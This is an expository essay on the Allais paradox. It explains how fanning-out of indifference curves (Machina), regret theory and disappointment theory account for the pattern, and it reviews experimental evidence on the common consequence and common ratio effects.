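# Fanning out, regret and disappointment as explanations of the Allais paradox

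## The Allais choices and how reliably people make them

The Allais paradox is a common pattern of choice between certain gambles over large sums of money. It conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953 as a thought experiment, and economists have since built theories that give up part of the standard account to explain it. In Mark Machina's 1982 analysis, a person's aversion to risk changes with how good the gambles are. In the regret theory of Graham Loomes, Robert Sugden and David Bell, from the early 1980s, people consider how they will feel about the option they turned down. In disappointment theories, most notably Faruk Gul's from 1991, people compare an outcome with what they expected from the gamble.

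Allais's questions were in francs. Later experimenters converted them to dollars, which gives these four gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Before reading on, decide which of A and B you would take, and then which of C and D.

Many people choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees a fortune, while B carries a small chance of winning nothing. In the second pair, they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance looks much like an 11% chance, so they choose D for its prize, which is five times as large. Each choice is easy to understand by itself, but making both, which is called the Allais pattern, conflicts with expected utility theory.

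### Why an expected-utility maximiser cannot choose A and D

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Utility, written u, measures how much an outcome is worth to the person. It need not be proportional to money, since a second million may add less than the first. Only the relative spacing of utilities matters, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, and leave u($1 million) unspecified.

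Someone who prefers A to B must then have

u($1 million) > 0.10 + 0.89 × u($1 million).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1 million) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10, or u($1 million) > 10/11. Preferring C to D requires the same condition. So a person takes A and C if their utility for $1 million is above 10/11, and B and D if it is below. No value, and therefore no degree of caution, yields A and D, unless the person is exactly indifferent in both pairs and picks arbitrarily.

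The assumption at fault is the independence axiom, under which a preference for one gamble over another must stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Machina sets out the usual defence in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, using a lopsided coin that lands heads 11% of the time. Before the toss, you pick either $1 million for sure or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. You receive your pick if the coin lands heads and $1 million if it lands tails. The overall probabilities are exactly those of A and B. If the tails prize is changed to nothing, they become those of C and D. Your pick matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case you face the same two options in both versions. On this argument, it would be odd for the tails prize to affect your pick.

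The Allais pattern is an example of what economists call a common consequence effect, in which a preference between two gambles changes because a different outcome replaces one that both gambles offer with the same probability. Here, an 89% chance of nothing replaces an 89% chance of $1 million.

### The probability triangle

Most later work on the paradox relies on a diagram that shows the conflict. It covers gambles over three outcomes: nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The horizontal axis shows the probability of nothing, and the vertical axis shows the probability of $5 million. The remaining probability is that of $1 million, so every gamble over the three outcomes is a point in a triangle. A is at the bottom left corner, (0, 0), B is at (0.01, 0.10), C is at (0.89, 0) and D is at (0.90, 0.10). B is 0.01 to the right of A and 0.10 above it, and D is in the same position relative to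 C. The lines AB and CD are therefore parallel, with a slope of 10, and equally long.

An indifference curve joins gambles that a person finds equally good. For an expected-utility maximiser with u($1 million) = v, a gamble with probability p of nothing and q of $5 million has expected utility q + v(1 − p − q). Holding that sum constant gives a straight line with slope v/(1 − v). This slope doesn't depend on p or q, so the indifference curves in the triangle are parallel, with better gambles lying up and to the left.

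The slope measures risk aversion. It is the number of percentage points of extra chance of $5 million that a person needs in order to accept one more percentage point of chance of getting nothing. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would have curves with a slope of 1/4. Preferring A to B requires a slope above 10, the value that corresponds to v = 10/11, and preferring D to C requires a slope below 10. Parallel lines all have the same slope, so they cannot produce both preferences. Anyone with the Allais pattern has steep curves near the corner where A lies and flatter ones near C and D. Machina generalised this arrangement and called it fanning out.

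### The common ratio effect

The best-known version of Allais's second example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their 1979 experiment, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. Yet 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid recount in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026). The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Under expected utility, preferring the sure 3,000 requires u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives the condition for preferring the 25% chance of 3,000, so anyone who makes the first choice should also make the second.

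When a preference changes because both chances of winning have shrunk by the same factor, economists call this a common ratio effect. It also violates independence, since cutting both chances to a quarter is the same as mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing. In a probability triangle for the outcomes 0, 3,000 and 4,000, the two pairs again lie on parallel lines, this time with a slope of 4, but the second line is only a quarter as long, which matters for the dispute over noise below.

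### How firm the Allais pattern is

For decades economists considered the pattern one of the most reliable findings about choice under risk. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko tested that belief by collecting the raw results of 83 experiments from 30 articles, with 9,152 observations. Each observation is one person's answers to both questions, so there are four possible patterns. Two fit expected utility, the third is the Allais pattern, and the fourth is its reverse, B with C, which violates the theory just as much.

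Pooling their counts gives the following shares.

| Payoffs | Consistent with expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Real | 64% | 16% | 20% |

Most people chose consistently with expected utility in both kinds of experiment. Violations were much more often in Allais's direction than in the opposite one when the money was hypothetical, but slightly less often when it was real.

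Experiments with real money don't show that the paradox disappears once people have something to lose, because they nearly always use small prizes and many also use different probabilities. A study in the collection by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller helps separate these effects. They put Allais's questions to a representative sample of the Dutch population. With hypothetical millions, 34% gave the Allais pattern. When the top prize was worth about $28, the share was 15% if the money was hypothetical and 19% if it was real. Prize size therefore mattered a good deal in this comparison, while real payment made little difference. Students in their laboratory were even more consistent. With the small prizes, only 5% violated expected utility in either direction when the money was hypothetical, and 8% when it was real.

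The statistical analysis by Blavatskyy and colleagues also links higher stakes to more frequent Allais choices. Their coefficients imply that a tenfold rise in the top prize raises the frequency of the Allais pattern by roughly 11 percentage points when the money is real and about 4 when it is hypothetical. Hypothetical payment adds about 10 points, but that estimate is no longer statistically significant once the standard errors allow for similarities among experiments from the same article. The pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one.

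The Allais pattern is about 13 percentage points more common when people see a plain list of prizes and probabilities than when they see a multi-stage gamble or a set of frequencies. The clearest case is John Conlisk's 1989 experiments, in which 44% of subjects offered the standard list gave the Allais pattern and 7% gave the reverse. When Conlisk broke the same gambles into three steps, 11% gave the Allais pattern and 17% the reverse. The staged version makes the shared 89% chance explicit, as the coin argument does, and people who see it that way mostly choose as the argument recommends.

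The finding that fits the received view least well is that the reverse pattern is usually more common than the Allais pattern when experimenters split the probability taken from the middle prize evenly between the best and worst prizes. The split here is uneven, since B moves 11 points of probability away from A's middle prize, 10 to $5 million and only 1 to nothing. With an even split, Chris Starmer found 9% Allais against 27% reverse in 1992, and Blavatskyy found 4% against 44% in 2013. One possible reason is that an uneven split makes the chances of winning in the second pair (11% and 10%) look nearly alike, so people attend to the prizes, whereas an even split removes the resemblance.

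Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the paradox is "fragile", which is fair for common consequence problems in general but too strong for Allais's own. Thirteen of the 83 experiments offered hypothetical millions at his exact probabilities, with the middle prize a fifth of the top one, in a plain list. In all thirteen, more people showed the Allais pattern (29% to 63%) than its reverse (3% to 16%). McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, similarly divide 81 of the experiments by whether they used Allais's probabilities. On average, the Allais pattern leads its reverse by 17 percentage points in the experiments that did and trails it by 3 in the rest.

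### Preference or noise

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently, and this inconsistency can look like a violation of expected utility even where the effects appear reliably. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and prefers the sure 3,000. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If random disturbances of about the same size affect every comparison, they will reverse the smaller difference more often. The person will then pick the safer option less often in the second pair, even though their preferences have not changed.

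McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. Participants state the sum that, received for certain, would be as good as a given gamble. They then state the sum that, received with a scaled-down probability, would be as good as the scaled-down gamble. Under expected utility the two sums are equal, whereas a person with a real common ratio preference gives a higher sum the second time. If the errors in the two answers average out, noise should not bias the comparison. Among 900 online participants, the researchers found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and showed how noise can produce a common ratio effect in people who lack the preference.

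Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), a group centred on the University of Zurich, accepted the criticism of the older evidence but did not accept the suggestion that the effect might be noise. In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, they had 115 students make each of 18 choices 11 times, and timed every answer. Their method uses the fact that people take longer and make more mistakes when they value two options almost equally. They count a preference for one option as revealed only if, among the answers given within any length of time, the person chose it at least as often as the alternative. If this condition holds, any model in a very broad family that fits the data must assign that option a higher utility, whatever the shape of the noise. Otherwise, they draw no conclusion.

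Every student was inconsistent at least once, yet the condition held in 89% of cases on average. The common ratio effect was strong. In the three sets of gambles, 52% to 65% of students preferred the riskier option after the scaling down, against 9% to 14% when the alternative was a sure sum. The common consequence effect, which appears in Allais's gambles A to D, was much weaker: 52% against 37% in one set, 53% against 34% in another, and no effect in the third. That weaker result is consistent with the 83 experiments, because the prizes were small. I find this study's evidence for the common ratio effect the hardest to explain away, because it concerns individuals and assumes so little about their errors.

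Echenique and Tserenjigmid criticised the valuation test itself. The noise McGranaghan's team considered affects utilities, but the test compares sums of money. Utility is not linear in money for anyone who is not risk-neutral, so errors that average to zero in utility do not average to zero in money. They prove that suitable noise can produce any pair of average valuations for a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser and a gamble with a better than even chance of winning. A version of the test that only counts which sum is larger avoids this problem, but it requires a strong assumption about how the errors in the two answers are related.

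They propose going back to choices with a stricter standard, which counts a common ratio effect only if a majority takes the safer option in the first pair and a majority takes the riskier one in the second. The simple noise described above can move one person's choices towards an even split but not past it. They applied this standard to the 143 designs that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) assembled in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, and found the effect in 41% of them and its reverse in 7%. In the choice data from the 2024 valuation study, the effect and its reverse each appeared in 10%.

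The inference is weakest when it moves from one person to a group. Suppose everyone in a group maximises expected utility, with two thirds preferring the safer option and the rest the riskier one. Everyone chooses according to their preference in the first pair, but in the second the cautious two thirds choose at random while the others make no mistakes. The safer option's share then falls from two thirds to one third, so the majority choice switches even though nobody's preferences have changed. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge such cases but reply that a test that allows for noise this uneven can detect almost nothing. In 10,000 simulated runs with choosers who violated expected utility, such a test detected the violation in 3, compared with 9,727 for the majority test.

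The case against valuations is also unsettled. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value the same gambles in four equivalent ways and got four different typical rankings. The errors in valuations therefore do not average out. In their model, though, the difference between two valuations is still informative if both are equally hard to make, and they judge that the paired design of 2024 meets this condition.

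The newest data narrow the disagreement. In their 2026 study, McGranaghan and colleagues collected both valuations and choices from 2,102 people at 20 combinations of probabilities, and the two methods gave broadly the same results. Both effects appeared near the classic examples. The common ratio effect weakened as the chances of winning were scaled down less, and it disappeared when they were cut by half or less. The common consequence effect depended instead on the chance of winning the top prize once the shared outcome is set aside, which is 10/11 in Allais's gambles. As that chance dropped towards 0.3, the effect reversed, which fits the older experiments with an even split, where the chance is one half.

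## Machina's fanning-out hypothesis

The idea that indifference curves fan out comes from Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*. The paper presents a method that lets economists keep most of the tools of expected utility theory when they study people who violate the independence axiom. It also proposes an empirical hypothesis about how such people's aversion to risk changes from one gamble to another. The method could be sound even if the hypothesis were false, and most later experiments are relevant only to the hypothesis.

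### Expected utility as a local approximation

Machina keeps the standard assumptions that people can compare any two gambles (completeness) and that if they prefer one gamble to a second and the second to a third, they prefer the first to the third (transitivity). A single number, V, can then represent how good each gamble is. For an expected-utility maximiser, V is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from $1 million to $5 million always adds the same amount. This linearity comes from the independence axiom. Machina drops that axiom and assumes only that V is smooth, meaning it has no jumps or kinks as the probabilities change.

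A smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification, and V behaves in the same way. Close to any gamble F, it is approximately linear in the probabilities, as it is for an expected-utility maximiser. So for very small changes from F, the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Machina calls this the local utility function, U(x; F), where x is an outcome. If G is a gamble close to F, then

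V(G) − V(F) ≈ the sum over all outcomes x of U(x; F) × (probability of x in G − probability of x in F).

When the possible outcomes form a fixed list, U(x; F) is the partial derivative of V with respect to the probability of x, which is how fast V rises as x becomes more likely. An expected-utility maximiser has the same local utility function at every gamble, while anyone else's varies from gamble to gamble.

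The simplest step beyond a linear V is a quadratic one, which Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, writes as

V = E[R] + ½(E[S])².

R and S each assign a number to every outcome, and E is the probability-weighted average. Differentiating gives the local utility U(x; F) = R(x) + S(x) × E[S]. Let R be 0, 1 and 1.15 for winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and let S be 0, 1 and 1. E[S] is then the chance of winning something. At gamble A that chance is 1, so the local utilities of the three outcomes are 0, 2 and 2.15. At gamble C the chance is 0.11, so the local utilities are 0, 1.11 and 1.26.

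Local utility functions describe only small changes, but together they also determine the effect of large ones. Suppose that local utility always increases with money. If one gamble stochastically dominates another, we can move from the dominated gamble to the dominating one in tiny steps along the straight line between them. Each step shifts a little probability from worse outcomes to better ones, which raises V because the local utility function at that point is increasing. V is therefore higher for the dominating gamble, however far apart the two gambles are.

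The same reasoning applies to risk aversion. If every local utility function is concave, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, then spreading out the outcomes without changing their average lowers V at every step. Machina also proved the converses. A person with a smooth V respects stochastic dominance everywhere only if all the local utility functions are increasing, and dislikes all such spreads only if they are all concave. The local utility functions in the quadratic example are both increasing and concave, since they rise by at least 1 over the first million dollars and by only 0.15 over the next four million.

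### Hypothesis II

Completeness, transitivity and smoothness rule out very little by themselves. Machina therefore adds a restriction on how the local utility functions differ from one another, which he calls Hypothesis II. (Hypothesis I, about the typical shape of a local utility function, plays no part in explaining the Allais pattern.) It uses a standard measure of risk aversion, the ratio −U''/U'. Here U' is the slope of the utility function and U'' is the rate at which that slope changes, so the ratio is higher when the function bends more sharply. Hypothesis II states that if gamble F* stochastically dominates gamble F, then

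−U''(x; F*)/U'(x; F*) ≥ −U''(x; F)/U'(x; F) for every x.

Machina hypothesized that people are at least as risk averse about small changes to a better gamble as about small changes to a worse one.

To see why this makes indifference curves fan out, note that the slope of the curve through any point in the probability triangle is

[U($1 million) − U(0)] / [U($5 million) − U($1 million)],

calculated with the local utilities at that point. A more concave function gains more over the first interval relative to the second, which makes the curve steeper. Moving up or to the left in the triangle always leads to a dominating gamble. Under Hypothesis II, then, the curves get steeper in those directions, or at least no flatter.

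In the quadratic example the slope is (1 + E[S])/0.15, which gives these values for Allais's gambles:

| Gamble | E[R] | E[S] | V | Slope of the indifference curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| B | 1.005 | 0.99 | 1.495 | 13.3 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.116 | 7.4 |
| D | 0.115 | 0.10 | 0.120 | 7.3 |

This person prefers A to B and D to C. The lines AB and CD both have a slope of 10, and the person's indifference curves are steeper than this near A and flatter near C.

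Machina's explanation is that people are especially sensitive to the probability of an outcome that is unusual for the gamble they are considering. Winning nothing would be an extraordinary misfortune for someone who was about to receive A, so even a 1% chance of it matters a great deal. For someone holding C it is the normal result, and a rise from 89% to 90% matters little. Machina also describes the pattern using the lopsided coin. Someone who gets heads when tails would have brought a fortune has already had bad luck and may not want to bear further risk. If tails would have brought nothing, heads is good luck, and they may be more willing to gamble.

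Machina proved that Hypothesis II is equivalent to the common consequence effect, in the sense that improving the shared outcome never makes a person less risk averse about the rest. The hypothesis also implies the common ratio effect, because dividing both chances of winning by the same number moves the gambles towards the lower right corner, where the curves are flatter. But a person can show the common ratio effect without satisfying Hypothesis II. Experiments support the common ratio effect more firmly, but that does not establish the hypothesis, and a systematic reversal of the common consequence effect is enough to refute it.

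The hypothesis also makes predictions about choices unlike Allais's. One concerns an accident that would cause a loss of a given size. Under expected utility, the cut in the accident's probability that would make up for a slightly larger loss is proportional to that probability, so it doubles if the accident becomes twice as likely. Under Hypothesis II it less than doubles. Another prediction concerns utility curves, which analysts measure by asking for the certainty equivalents of gambles with a fixed chance of the better prize. For an expected-utility maximiser, any fixed chance should yield the same curve. Fanning out implies that a higher chance yields a higher curve, and Machina cites experiments by Uday Karmarkar in which three of four subjects clearly showed this.

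### Tests away from Allais's gambles

Allais's questions compare the lower left corner of the triangle with the lower right, but Hypothesis II applies to the whole triangle. MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio (1991), in *Animals' Choices Over Uncertain Outcomes*, tested other regions by giving rats versions of the common ratio problem. The rats' choices showed fanning out at the lower right, where the worst outcome is likely, but fanning in at the upper left, where the best outcome is likely. Fanning in was strongest when at least one gamble offered some chance of all three outcomes.

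Experiments with people also produced evidence against the hypothesis. *Testing between Alternative Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Battalio, Kagel and Jiranyakul, 1990) identified conditions that systematically produce fanning in, and found that none of the rival theories it examined consistently fitted people's choices. *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves* (Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald, 1990) found that when the outcomes are losses, the hypothesis can fail even at the lower right of the triangle, both in rats and in people who faced real losses.

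The economist William Neilson responded in 1992 with the mixed fan hypothesis, under which indifference curves fan out among less attractive gambles and fan in among more attractive ones. This shape keeps Machina's account of the Allais pattern and fits the rats' behaviour at the upper left. Gul's disappointment theory also predicts this shape.

Hypothesis II does not fit an experiment in Prelec's *A "Pseudo-endowment" Effect, and its Implications for Some Recent Nonexpected Utility Models* (1990). Prelec asked 33 Harvard undergraduates to choose between a 2% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000, and 73% preferred the 2% chance. He also asked them to choose between a 34% chance of $20,000 and a gamble with a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000, and 82% chose the gamble that included the larger prize. Both questions involve giving up a 2% chance of $20,000 for a 1% chance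 of $30,000, but the gambles in the second question are much better. Under Hypothesis II, people should be no more willing to make the exchange there. Yet 55% of the students refused it in the first question and accepted it in the second, and none did the reverse.

Prelec explains the result by treating each percentage point of probability as a lottery ticket. Someone with two tickets who trades them for one better ticket halves the chance of winning anything, while someone with 34 who trades two for one still has 33 and hardly notices the difference. Prelec calls this a pseudo-endowment effect, because people with more tickets behave as if they were richer and could take more risk. His gambles lie along the bottom edge of the triangle, towards the right, where a mixed fan should still fan out. They also split the probability taken from the middle prize evenly, and Blavatskyy and colleagues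 usually found the reverse of the Allais pattern to be more common under that condition.

The sample was only 33 students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but fanning in was also more common than fanning out in Prelec's three other tests, one of which contained a typographical error. He concedes that fanning out is easier to produce. In the most thorough study then available, by Colin Camerer, only 4 of 36 tests showed fanning in.

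The 2026 mapping by McGranaghan and colleagues is much larger and provides the strongest evidence against Hypothesis II. The same people answer linked questions that measure the common ratio effect, the common consequence effect and their attitude to mixtures of gambles. In one question, for example, they compare $9 for sure with a 90% chance of $9, a 3% chance of a larger prize and a 7% chance of nothing. In another from the same set, they compare a 10% chance of $9 with a 3% chance of the larger prize. In each, they state how large that prize must be to make the two options equally good.

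Hypothesis II implies that people should demand at least as large a prize in the question with the sure $9, because its gambles are better. On average they demanded a smaller one in problems like this, where the common consequence effect reverses. People also tended to prefer a mixture of the sure sum and the gamble to either alone. These two tendencies, together with the ordinary common ratio effect, formed the most common of 27 possible individual patterns, but that pattern accounted for only 15% of observations. Individual responses therefore varied a lot around the averages. The researchers attribute about half of this variation to real differences in preference and the rest to noise.

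### What survives without Hypothesis II

Fanning in anywhere in the triangle refutes Hypothesis II as a general law, but it does not refute Machina's method, because a smooth V can have indifference curves that fan in, fan out or do both. MacDonald and colleagues make the same point about their rats. They also found that the rats' indifference curves were bent, which violates the betweenness axiom that a mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both. Prelec's students violated betweenness as well. Most preferred a 32% chance of $20,000 combined with a 1% chance of $30,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000, and preferred the 34% chance of $20,000 to a 17% chance of $30,000, although the combination is a mixture of the other two gambles. These results count against theories that require straight indifference curves, but Machina's method allows curved ones.

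McGranaghan and colleagues even explain their own data with a smooth V. In their model, which is a version of Machina's quadratic form, people trade off the total chance of winning something against how much they value the possible winnings. The quadratic example above would not fit these data, because people in the experiment tended to like mixtures. The example's squared term makes a mixture of two equally good gambles worse than either, unless both gambles offer the same chance of winning something.

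Machina's method requires that some ranking of gambles by their probabilities can describe people's choices, and he acknowledges that preference reversals are evidence against this. In experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but set a higher selling price on the bet they had rejected. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did this in every pair where they chose the likelier prize. If V determined both answers, the chosen bet would also have the higher price. Intransitive cycles, which regret theory allows, would conflict with any V for a similar reason. The effects of presentation in John Conlisk's experiments also conflict with any V, because V depends on the probabilities alone.

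The method's flexibility is also its main weakness as an explanation of the Allais pattern. Without Hypothesis II, the method shows that a consistent ranking can produce the pattern, but gives no reason to expect it rather than the reverse pattern.

### Allais's objection to local utility

Allais rejected the method. In 1988 he published what he called an impossibility theorem, arguing that local utility functions cannot be well defined for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The gambles in the Allais paradox have at most three outcomes, so the method could not explain the paradox if he were right.

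Machina (1995), in *2 Errors in the Allais Impossibility Theorem*, replied that the argument contains two mistakes. The first is the assumption that two local utility functions must have the same shape, apart from a change of origin and scale, even when they measure outcomes in units that are not proportional to each other. A function of dollars and a function of the logarithm of dollars can assign the same utility to every prize and still have different shapes. The second is an incorrect derivation of the local utility function, which either uses a formula outside the range where it holds or applies the chain rule at a point where the function has no derivative. Allais (1995), in *The Real Foundations of the Alleged Errors in Allais Impossibility Theorem*, answered in the same issue that the proof was correct and rested on five properties that Machina had repeatedly accepted.

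The quadratic example supports Machina on the main point. Its local utilities are ordinary partial derivatives that anyone can calculate at each of Allais's gambles. They are unique except that the same constant can be added to all three, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A ranking of gambles over three outcomes does not determine the local utility of any other sum of money, but choices among those gambles do not depend on it.

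### The sure-loss argument

A more influential objection is that people who violate independence will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off whatever happens. In *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) studied trades in which someone offers the person a new gamble to replace the rest of the original one after part of the uncertainty is settled.

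The person in the quadratic example appears vulnerable to such trades. Suppose that a coin lands heads 11% of the time, and that this person owns gamble C in the form of a promise of $1 million if it does. The trades go as follows:

1. Before the toss, a dealer offers to replace the promise with a 10/11 chance of $5 million if the coin lands heads. The overall probabilities are those of D, which the person prefers to C, so they pay a small fee to switch.
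2. If the coin lands tails, they win nothing and have lost the fee.
3. If it lands heads, the dealer offers to swap the 10/11 chance of $5 million for $1 million, for another small fee. V is 1.459 for the gamble and 1.5 for the sure million, so they pay again.

They end up with what C would have given them, $1 million after heads and nothing after tails, but they have paid one or two fees. They would have done better to refuse both trades, however the coin landed.

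In the 1985 essay, Machina answers that violating independence does not by itself make a person exploitable. If all the local utility functions are increasing, a dominating gamble always has a higher V. Since each trade must raise V, no series of trades can end in a gamble that the original dominates. This is correct as long as the person compares complete gambles every time, but in step 3 they compare only what remains after the toss.

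Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, challenges that step because it assumes consequentialism, the principle that people should ignore risks they have already run and treat the rest of a decision as new. Consequentialism extends the separation between possible outcomes to sequences of choices, but people who violate independence reject that separation. On Machina's view, the 89% chance of nothing still matters after the coin has landed heads. The person is still choosing between the whole of D and the whole of C, so they prefer D as before and refuse the dealer's second offer.

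This avoids the loss, but two people with the same preferences can then face identical options and choose differently because of a toss that is already over. Someone offered the choice in step 3 without any previous toss would take the $1 million. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends independence as a requirement of rationality and finds a related response unsatisfactory, in which people stick to their original plan. Either they act against what they prefer at the moment of choice, or their preferences have changed, which does not defend the original ones. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues instead that if people value facing one pattern of risk over another for its own sake, and not just for the outcomes it may bring, then losing money in the dealer's trades is not enough to show that they are irrational.

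## Regret theory

Machina gave up the independence axiom but kept transitivity, while regret theory assumes neither. In regret theory, how much people want a gamble depends on what they must turn down to get it, so a gamble has no fixed value.

If you choose B and win nothing, you know your choice cost you the $1 million that A would certainly have paid. If you choose D and win nothing, you have less to regret, because C would probably have paid nothing too. Someone who anticipates regret therefore has a reason to avoid B that hardly applies to D.

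David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) proposes that people accept a lower financial return to avoid regret, and that a sum of money therefore does not fully describe an outcome. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year. Their version is easier to apply to Allais's gambles.

### The regret rule

The theory divides the future into possible states of the world. In a lottery, for example, each state could be a different ticket winning. Each option gives an outcome in each state. Every outcome has a choiceless utility, which is the value it would have to someone who received it without choosing it, and so without regret.

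Suppose that in some state the first option gives choiceless utility c1 and the second gives c2. A person who took the first ends up with c1 + R(c1 − c2). The function R is positive if the person did better than they would have with the other option (Loomes and Sugden call this rejoicing) and negative if they did worse, which is regret. Taking the second option would have given them c2 + R(c2 − c1). If z stands for c1 − c2, the first option's advantage in that state is

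Q(z) = z + R(z) − R(−z).

The person weights this advantage by the probability p of each state, and chooses the first option if

the sum over all states of p × Q(c1 − c2) is positive.

Swapping the two options only reverses the sign, so Q(−z) = −Q(z). If Q is a straight line, the rule is the same as maximising expected choiceless utility. Loomes and Sugden assume instead that Q is convex for positive z, so that a gap twice as large counts more than twice as much. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives Bell's formula as R(z) = 1 − exp(−λz) for some positive λ, so falling short by a given amount hurts more than coming out ahead by the same amount pleases. Q(z) is then z + exp(λz) − exp(−λz), which is also convex for positive z.

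### Allais's gambles with separate draws

Let the choiceless utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.25, and let Q(z) = z² for positive z. Without regret, a person with these utilities would choose B over A and D over C. B has an expected utility of 1.015, compared with 1 for A, and D has 0.125, compared with 0.11 for C.

Regret reverses the first choice. In the 1% of cases where B pays nothing, A is ahead by 1, which contributes 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 in A's favour. In the 10% of cases where B pays $5 million, B is ahead by 0.25, which contributes 0.10 × 0.25² = 0.00625 in B's favour. The other 89% contribute nothing because the two gambles pay the same, so A is chosen by 0.01 to 0.00625.

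For C and D, suppose that a separate draw settles each gamble. There are four possible combinations of results:

| Result | Probability | Gap in utility | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only D pays | 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 | 1.25 | 0.139 for D |
| Both pay | 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011 | 0.25 | 0.001 for D |
| Only C pays | 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.099 | 1 | 0.099 for C |
| Neither pays | 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.801 | 0 | 0 |

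D wins by 0.140 to 0.099, which completes the Allais pattern.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, work through the same four gambles without fixing Q. They find that the pattern requires

Q(gap from nothing to $5 million) > Q(gap from nothing to $1 million) + Q(gap from $1 million to $5 million).

One large gap must count for more than the same gap split into two pieces. In the example, the large gap counts for 1.5625 and the two pieces together count for 1.0625. They describe this condition as sufficient for anyone who prefers A to B, but it is only necessary. The difference between the two values, multiplied by 0.089, must also exceed the margin by which A beats B. In the example, this product is 0.0445 and the margin is 0.00375.

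They also give an example where the utility of money depends on a person's existing wealth. With one set of parameters, people who start with less than about $21,000 show the Allais pattern, and richer people choose B and D. The model's predictions depend on the size of the prizes relative to the person's wealth, so it also fits the finding that the pattern is less common when the prizes are small.

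### The same gambles on shared tickets

A single draw can also settle both gambles. Imagine 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

C still has an 11% chance of $1 million and D a 10% chance of $5 million, but the comparisons are different. C is ahead by 1 on one ticket and behind by 0.25 on ten, so the regret rule favors C, with 0.01 against 0.00625 for D. These are exactly the figures for A against B. The last 89 tickets pay the same under both gambles, so they contribute Q(0) = 0 whatever the shared prize is. Someone who follows the rule must therefore choose either A and C or B and D, and the Allais pattern should disappear.

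In this example it vanishes only if the overlap is complete. If C and D had nine winning tickets in common instead of ten, D would still be preferred by a small margin.

This prediction separates regret theory from theories, including Machina's, in which a gamble's value depends only on its own probabilities. In those theories, moving prizes between tickets makes no difference as long as the probabilities stay the same. The prediction also exposes a gap in regret theory's explanation of the original paradox. Allais's questions give the chances in each gamble but not how the draws are related, so the explanation works only if people imagine separate draws, or at least less than complete overlap.

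### Experiments on the layout

A juxtaposition effect is a change in preference that comes from rearranging prizes across states. In *Probability and Juxtaposition Effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1989) used common ratio problems with real gains and losses to measure such effects separately from the effects of the probabilities. They found juxtaposition effects, as did other experiments in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

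The same researchers soon questioned this evidence. Starmer and Sugden's *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) considers a different explanation, called event splitting, in which an outcome carries more weight when it appears in several separate events, even if its total probability is unchanged. In the ticket table, C's $1 million appears in two columns and D's $5 million in only one, so event splitting would make C more attractive, as regret theory also predicts. Starmer and Sugden tested the two influences independently and concluded that event splitting was largely responsible for the earlier results. Humphrey's *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects* (1995) confirmed this conclusion with a further experiment that tested the two explanations under both complete and incomplete information.

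*Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) reports a newer experiment that gives more support to the idea that people compare options with each other. Each participant faced three versions of the Allais paradox twice, once with independent payoffs and once with payoffs that depended on each other. In all three versions, the Allais pattern was more than twice as common when the payoffs were independent. The pattern persisted when the payoffs were dependent, although it should have disappeared if regret were the whole explanation.

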